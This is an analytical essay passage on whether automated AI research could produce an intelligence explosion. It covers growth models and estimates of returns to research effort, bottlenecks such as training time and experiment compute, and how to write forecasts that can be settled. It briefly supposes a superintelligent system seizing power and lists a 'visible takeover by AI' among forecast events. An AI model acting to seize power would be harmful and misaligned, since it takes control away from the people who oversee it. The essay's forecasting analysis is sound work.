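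If the later doublings instead take only 3 papers and 4.5 papers, two researchers need one and a half months for the 3 papers, and four researchers need just over a month for the 4.5. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would pass every finite level within eight months of the start. Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time efficiency does, and slow down if it grows faster. If the number of papers also doubles each time, every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

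The full model replaces papers with two quantities, software efficiency (A) and research labour (L), and takes three steps:

1. More labour makes efficiency grow faster: growth rate of A = k × L^λ, where k is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
2. Ideas get harder to find as software improves: growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β. A larger β means that they get harder more quickly.
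3. AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives: growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), where c is another constant.

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. Eth and Davidson call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

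This r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the paper-writing example, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs one and a half times as many.

The economist Charles Jones proposed the first two steps in 1995 to describe whole economies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology as a whole has the same form, and its exponents give an r of only 0.31. The loop would fade quickly at that value, so the case for a software explosion depends on AI software being unusually easy to improve.

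A feedback loop that is fading can still produce rapid progress for a while. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in less than a year. If r is 3 instead, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both cases might count as explosions under a compression definition, but progress keeps speeding up only in the second.

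### Two quantities called r

Readers who compare papers need to check which r each one uses. Ord writes the growth equation as dA/dt = k × A^r, where dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. His r is therefore 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson's is λ ÷ β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so they agree about whether progress accelerates. Away from 1, they are generally different numbers. The conversion is:

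Ord's r = 1 + β × (Eth and Davidson's r − 1)

| Case | λ | β | Eth and Davidson's r | Ord's r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as a whole | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | −0.65 | 3.1 times |
| Break-even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same |
| Heavy duplication, slow rise in difficulty | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 84% |
| No duplication, faster rise in difficulty | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% |

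The last two rows have the same λ ÷ β but accelerate at different rates. Eth and Davidson's r shows whether the loop speeds up, but a forecaster also needs λ − β to work out how quickly.

### The estimates and their data

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli does this calculation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.86, whose ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort has therefore produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

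Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill measured progress by how much less computing power it took to train a system to a given level, and research effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r for computer chess, which has a longer record of progress but is less relevant to modern AI.

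| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1, at which the acceleration would fade. The two estimates for computer vision agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they cover the same field.

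Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency (A) rises in proportion to A^0.39. Progress becomes ten times as fast after efficiency doubles about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent figure for training efficiency, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

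The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. Its λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work would make the gain less than double. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. With a λ of 1 and the same λ ÷ β, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months instead of 17, which doesn't change the conclusion.

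Problems with the data could change the estimate of r more. The data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed larger computers. Tadepalli cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. Efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. Dividing that rate by the same growth in staff would give an r of about 0.1.

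An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic. A company that stopped adding chips would keep the benefits of its present scale, and it might still find methods that work especially well at that scale. But it would lose the easy improvements that researchers find each time they move to a larger scale.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out gains from fine-tuning and from the software that lets models use tools. Forethought suggests that such gains could up to double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on which neighbouring fields the count includes. Researchers also measured how much cheaper training became, which allows a more capable system for the same money, but the size of the AI workforce in the model depends directly on the cost of running a system.

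Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to lie only slightly above human ability. They point out that companies will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

With a constant r above 1, the model always reaches infinity at a definite date. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling times would add up to about 19 months, only two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on assuming that the growth rate rises as a fixed power of A and that every improvement immediately helps with the next one.

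Suppose instead that A rises by A × log A per unit of time. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they would have more colleagues' ideas to use. The percentage growth rate would keep rising, so A would eventually overtake any exponential but remain finite on every date. Despite his association with the word "singularity", Kurzweil preferred this equation because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

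In a continuous model, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. Ord argues that this behavior becomes the normal case once the model includes generation time, the time for one full turn of the feedback loop. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite.

For ability to reach infinity, generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and ability must not level off. The size of each gain matters little. If generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per generation, however large, can produce a singularity. If the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 for the nth generation, a singularity is possible even if the gains themselves shrink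 as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

Suppose each generation of AI doubles ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. The total time is 12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 months, so ability would pass every finite level before the end of month 40. Now suppose no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because of training time.

| Generation | Ability compared with the start | Finished in month, with no minimum | Finished in month, with a three-month minimum |
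|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 16 times | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 38.9 | 48.4 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 39.97 | 78.4 |

The three-month minimum takes effect at the fifth generation, which would otherwise take 2.9 months. From then on, ability doubles every three months, which is steady exponential growth. The twentieth generation takes three months instead of about ten hours.

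The minimum generation length removes the singularity, but progress is still fast. Ability doubled in the first year and now rises 16-fold every year, so six months bring as much progress as two years did at the original pace. Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Progress would speed up while AI shortened the generations, continue at a fast, steady rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the system approached some ceiling. The available chips, the training data or the neural-network approach itself might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence.

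### The time needed for training

The three-month figure is realistic for today's largest training runs, which is a problem for Chan and colleagues' 17 months. In their calculation, the last four doublings together take little more than three months. A model that began training at the start of that period would barely finish by the end, so it couldn't help with the doublings in between.

Developers can get around the problem if they keep improving a finished model with better tools, instructions and fine-tuning. They can also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models larger. In an example from Forethought, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. The incentive to shorten training would grow during an explosion, because a model that took months to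 train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

Eth and Davidson therefore expect long training to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. Ord agrees that developers could shorten the loops substantially, but doubts they can keep shortening any of them indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how effective the workarounds can be.

### Computing power for experiments

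The standard model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for their experiments. In the square-root model from the last section, doubling labour while experiments stay fixed has the same effect as multiplying both by only 1.4. If the published estimates of r describe labour and experiments growing together, the condition for acceleration then changes from r > 1 to r ÷ 2 > 1. An r of 1.9 becomes 0.95 and an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6. Both are below 1, so neither loop sustains its acceleration.

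More efficient software might solve this by letting a company run more experiments on the same chips. If each experiment needs half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many. But the same improvement lets it build a more powerful leading model. If experiments are informative only when they are a fixed fraction of that model's size, they must grow with it, and the company can run no more of them than before.

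Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied this question with the limited data available. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but it remains unclear whether experiments do need this. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power range from not at all to fairly easily, depending on the assumptions.

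Small experiments may be enough. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. A very large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment began, choose the most informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than knowing whether a new method will work at that scale. Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 in response to the objection.

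### Tasks that AI can't do

The model's third step assumes that AI does all the research, so no human tasks slow it down. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead uses a share of tasks that AI can do, which rises as AI improves but never quite reaches 100%.

In this model, an acceleration lasts only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly. The slower of these two kinds of progress sets the overall pace. If AI only becomes more efficient, the human tasks still limit progress, while new capabilities alone spread the same chips over more tasks without adding to the amount of AI labour.

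Tadepalli estimates how the share of work done by humans shrinks, using METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work people still do. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but better software accounts for only about 46% of that growth. Software alone would therefore double the horizon roughly every nine and a half months.

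This is fast enough by Tadepalli's estimates, which put returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. The ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either kind of progress could be too slow. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, 49% produced a lasting acceleration. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

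The 49% depends on the choice of ranges, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. It also leaves out computing power for experiments. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the draws where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

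The capability estimate is probably the less reliable of the two. It assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, and it relies on 96 METR tasks, mostly in software. A short decision about which research direction to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, AI could reach a longer time horizon and still be unable to do the most important human tasks.

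### Efficiency mistaken for intelligence

A loop that lasts may still produce only what Ord calls a "labour explosion", with more AI researchers but not better ones. Tadepalli's model, which treats each research task separately, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a task.

Ord treats the efficiency model as a lower bound. A company that could make its AI either cheaper or more intelligent would choose the best mixture, so it should do at least as well as one that could only make it cheaper. This is reasonable for the speed of research, but it doesn't show that the final system would be more intelligent in every field. Even unlimited computing power might not help a system learn a subject where nothing can reliably grade its answers.

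There is also no agreed definition of a doubling of intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns a wide range of skills, rather than how many skills it has. By that standard, a model that could do far more tasks than its predecessor would be no more intelligent if it needed proportionally more training to learn them.

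Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its success rate reaches only 100%, but the average time between its failures becomes infinite. METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean the system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

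### Two sceptics

Chollet had also argued more generally against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brain can't become vastly more capable by redesigning itself in isolation. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more. Yet the number of scientists had grown exponentially while progress, in his judgement, had been roughly linear.

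The comparison with science is a good argument for a large β, but a weaker one about AI, because a discovery in physics doesn't double the number of physicists, whereas a doubling of AI efficiency can double the number of AI researchers within months. Whether progress looks "roughly linear" also depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess. Chollet wrote before large language models, which have since taken over much of the routine work of AI research, but his point about bottlenecks outside the system still applies to experiments, data and the judgement of human researchers.

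Naam published a newer sceptical case on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, in September 2026, after a long private debate with Smith. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes Naam's post as an argument that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Naam argues against the belief, widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, that AI will "take off" as it gets better at improving itself.

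"Not imminent" is a claim about timing, and it could be true even if r is well above 1. The standard model starts when AI does all the research, and r doesn't measure when that will happen. Chan and colleagues also think that the gains from automation are still below the threshold, although they consider newer systems likely to be approaching it. Someone could accept their estimate of r and still agree with Naam if they expect the last human tasks to take decades to automate.

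Smith has since come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should focus on an explosion. Ord gives that doubt some support by noting that even a steady tenfold speed-up, without self-sustaining acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers.

### Telling a lasting loop from a fading one

The most direct test would be to time successive doublings of efficiency while staff and chips stay fixed. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the next two would take about 3.4 and 2.6 months with Chan and colleagues' average figures. With an r of 0.7 and no duplicated work, they would instead take about 6.1 and 8.2 months. Researchers could tell the two cases apart within a year if they could measure a doubling to within a month or so.

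Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for this test, so analysts would have to subtract the effect of new chips and staff. That is difficult while companies keep most of the data private. Analysts would also have to ignore the initial speedup when AI takes over a task, because it happens even if r is far below 1. Only the later doublings show whether the gain compounds.

| What to observe | In a lasting loop | In a fading loop |
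|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of efficiency, with staff and chips fixed | Gets shorter | Gets longer after an initial jump |
| Research effort needed for the next doubling | Less than twice the last | More than twice the last |
| Generation time | Keeps falling, or stays short while gains per generation grow | Stays long while gains shrink |
| Share of research that only people can do | Keeps shrinking quickly | Levels off around a few essential tasks |
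| Small experiments | Still predict what works in the largest models | Predict it less and less well |

Generation time needs to be reported separately because doubling time alone doesn't show whether generations are getting shorter. If every generation takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time keeps falling even though the loop is no faster. Ord suggests requiring companies to report generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. If those times stop falling while the gains per generation stay the same size, growth has stopped accelerating and become steady, though it may be very fast.

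Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much progress each increase in research effort produces, and what limits they encounter on computing power, data and training time. Repeated estimates of r would be more informative than a single one, because an r of 1.5 that is falling quickly may soon drop below 1. But Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can establish whether growth eventually reaches infinity, because that depends on the whole path. Forecasting the next few doublings is much less demanding, since the estimates only have to hold over that range.

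## Writing a forecast that can be settled

Estimates of the next few doublings become a forecast only when someone specifies what will count, by what date, and who will judge. Some forecasters have asked about economic output and others about what AI systems can do. In surveys, researchers have said whether they think the argument for an explosion is sound. A newer question is how many years of progress will fit into one year. Each kind of question makes part of the answer easy to check but leaves another part open.

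### Economic output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Output has grown by an average of about 3.7% a year since 2000, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

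The test's main advantage is that statistical offices already measure output, so nobody needs access to an AI company to check the result. Researchers can also apply it to the past. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates for these early dates are very rough. The industrial revolution was slow by this standard.

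A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays near 100 and AI output triples every year, from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. It roughly doubles over the first four years, then doubles again in the fifth. A little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. Yet two years before the one-year doubling began, the economy was growing only 7% a year. If AI output instead rose tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, and the takeoff would be fast.

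Output is a late signal, however, because a company could have a superintelligent system for months before the system changed how many houses or cars the world produced. Someone who expects such a system to seize power may expect no boom at all, so the test can't settle that person's disagreement with Christiano. The test also has no deadline, so the question will never be settled if output never doubles within four years.

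Another problem is that the way statisticians add up output can hide large differences in what AI achieved. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same money then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys only about 2 times as many, even though those goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case.

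### Ability milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Its best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). The companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), divides the path to superintelligence into four milestones. It assumes that the first is reached in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards.

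| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date (80% interval) | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work on AI research, much faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 times |
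| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best person's | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best person | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | None | 2,000 times |

The dates come from the last two columns. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to cross each gap with a fixed supply of chips, then simulated how much faster AI would cross it. Work that would take people 19 years would take AI about nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The simulation gives roughly four months because the speed-up rises as the work proceeds. The inputs are largely judgement, as the wide intervals suggest. For the last gap, the 80% interval for human work runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

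The speed-ups apply only to software, so they aren't directly comparable with a progress multiplier for AI as a whole. If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress, an overall multiplier of 1.7 corresponds to 2.1 to 2.4 for software, well below the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder.

Milestones can show early that a forecast is wrong. If the superhuman coder arrives and software progress hardly changes, the dates forecast for later milestones lose much of their support. But outsiders can't check whether a milestone has been reached. The full definition of a superhuman coder requires that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its top coder. The third milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, is even harder to check because nobody has a scale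 for the value of research that its definition requires. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth 16 times the best researcher's.

The group later adopted definitions based on what a company would choose. An automated coder exists once the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, now exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. These choices are easier to picture, and an anonymous poll of research managers could give a rough answer. But no company will face them, and a company might prefer the AI researchers well before they were 30 times as fast as the best person. A SAR forecast made in 2025 and one made in late 2026 may therefore refer to different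 events.

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that, when it was published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI but their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

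*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because METR's time horizons had been growing faster than expected. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecasting question that fixes the required horizon in advance separates the effect of new data from the effect of a looser requirement.

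### Asking whether the argument is right

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about an intelligence explosion three times since 2016. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up technology, including AI itself, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They then say how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer fell in the 41% to 60% band in all three surveys.

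Repeating the wording makes the surveys comparable, and the latest one had 299 answers to this question. But a band 20 points wide could hide a large change of opinion. More importantly, the question has no outcome that would settle it. The argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a researcher can call it broadly correct and still think the effect is unlikely. The argument also applies only if AI does nearly all research, and it has no date.

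A related question in the same surveys is closer to a forecast. Researchers estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These answers don't contradict the roughly even odds on the argument, because the events and periods differ. But they show that it would be misleading to report that researchers "give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance".

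### Asking about compressed progress

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that asked a much more exact question. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year. The two-year period would have to begin by January 2027 to end before 2029.

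The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who had earned that title by making unusually accurate predictions on general subjects. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after the main stage of training were the most likely source of an acceleration.

The participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, with nearly all of the change coming from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected that result or thought it would add little. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, since many expected models to reach the top of it by 2027 anyway.

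The superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about what a speed-up would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. With so few participants, replacing one or two people could have changed any of these medians. Later results give some reason to trust the experts more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

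Unlike the survey question, METR's question has a baseline, a threshold and a duration. Its weak point is the measure. No single test can compare models with such different abilities, so the study relied on a hypothetical panel of experts, which nobody has convened, to judge when two models had equal economic value.

Interviews lack numerical precision but show how researchers understand the words. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but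 16 of the transcripts included technical doubts about explosive growth. The sample wasn't random and a single researcher developed the categories for the answers, so these counts describe only the participants.

The interviewers told participants that an intelligence explosion means AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each generation brings the same proportional gain and arrives sooner than the last, growth is faster than exponential. The interview script in the paper's appendix has another version, which includes "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". A participant could easily accept the first version and reject the second.

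Participants also suggested milestones that would change their minds, such as a model that could write 10,000 lines of correct code or AI that made researchers ten times as productive. The second shows why a milestone needs a specified method of measurement. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift by a factor of about 12, which might meet the milestone, but estimates based on surveys, transcripts or code output are usually much lower.

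### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led several forecasters to revise their dates within weeks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. They extrapolated to a SAR in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use figures from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent of each other.

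The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published three of the other forecasts. He gave his own in an essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Christiano gave his in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz responded to the first few forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He pointed out that people use "timelines" for several different events: the arrival of an ability, its first physical effects, the point of no return, a visible takeover by AI and human extinction.

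| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A SAR, by the preference definition | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | A SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
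| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if development does not slow |
| Erdil | A software feedback loop on fixed compute, bringing perhaps ten years of progress in six months | 10% to 20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Only Erdil's first forecast is about an intelligence explosion in the compressed sense. The others give dates for a level of ability, which AI could reach with or without an explosion. Christiano's forecast could also produce an odd result under his own test. If superintelligence arrived next year and world output soon doubled within a year, takeoff would count as fast because output would not have doubled over an earlier four-year period. At recent growth rates, it rises only about 16% in four years.

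Forecasts from the same conversation can be about different events. In his introduction, Patel says that Erdil gives around a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance to the software loop happening over the next three years, to late 2029. If AI surpassed every expert in 2028 because companies had built far larger data centres, the event Patel describes would have happened without the software loop.

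Scoring these predictions requires precise terms from the start, although philosophers usually argue that precision can come later. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years". This describes his change of mind clearly enough, but no later event could show it to be right or wrong. The condition that development doesn't slow also needs a definition. If companies agree on a mild limit and the SAR arrives in 2029, a forecaster could call the prediction void, while a critic would call it false.

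### Common faults

If a forecast's baseline is undefined, its threshold can vary severalfold. The AI Impacts survey asks about progress becoming ten times as fast after AI does nearly all research. Respondents may measure that increase from the moment of automation or from the day of the survey. If AI has already tripled the pace of progress by the time it automates research, ten times that pace is 30 times the pace on the day of the survey.

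Growth in computing power can also push a measure past its threshold without any contribution from AI. METR's pilot question has this weakness in principle, because effective compute includes chips. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, fourfold from computing power and 2.5-fold from algorithms. If algorithms stayed on trend, reaching three times the pace would take a 400-fold rise in computing power every year, which no company could buy, but reaching 1.3 times the pace would take only an eightfold rise. A separate condition about the cause is therefore more important when the threshold is lower.

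Some questions depend on evidence that companies hold privately. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November revisions, notes that the public version of METR's assessment omitted the specific evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Companies may also keep the models hidden. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. A question can refer to private facts, but its writer has to name someone who will see them and specify how the question will be settled if that person can't publish.

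Benchmarks eventually stop measuring progress, sometimes before the question closes. METR's time horizon was the main basis for the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding until August 2026. By then, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it unclear which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They based their forecasts instead on revenue and on how much AI raises programmers' productivity. Both have more room to grow, though self-reports can exaggerate productivity gains, and a price war could reduce revenue even as AI became more capable.

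Forecasters may interpret even a carefully worded question differently. METR and its partners worked hard on their definitions, but in the written explanations, experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters were divided. Part of their disagreement about the effects of a speed-up may therefore have arisen because they imagined different scenarios. Asking a few people to explain the question in their own words before it opens would catch some of these differences with little effort.

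### A complete question

The following question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because anyone can look up the scores.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI progress run at three times its earlier pace for a year, mainly because of AI's own research? |
| Measure | The highest ECI score among models that the public can use |
| Baseline | The average yearly gain from 1 April 2024 to 30 September 2025, about 15 points |
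| Threshold | A gain of at least three times the baseline, about 45 points |
| Duration | Any twelve months that begin on or after 1 January 2027 and end by 31 December 2029 |
| Cause | AI's research work accounts for more than half of the gain above the baseline. If a company buys extra chips because AI has given it more experiments to run, the effect of those chips does not count |
| Source | Epoch AI for the scores, all from one version of the index. For the cause, a public report by an outside body with access to the internal records of the company that leads at the end |
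| Fallback judge | Three people, named before the question opens, who decide by majority if Epoch AI stops publishing the index, if the leading model scores above 95% on most of its benchmarks, or if no outside report appears within six months |

The threshold is three because the pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024 when reasoning models arrived, without much help from AI. With a threshold of two, a similar speedup could count as an explosion if its cause were misjudged. Three is also just above the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got for Anthropic by varying its assumptions.

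All the scores must come from one version of the index because new benchmarks can shift old results. If a later version stretched the scale and made the baseline 20 points a year, the threshold would become 60.

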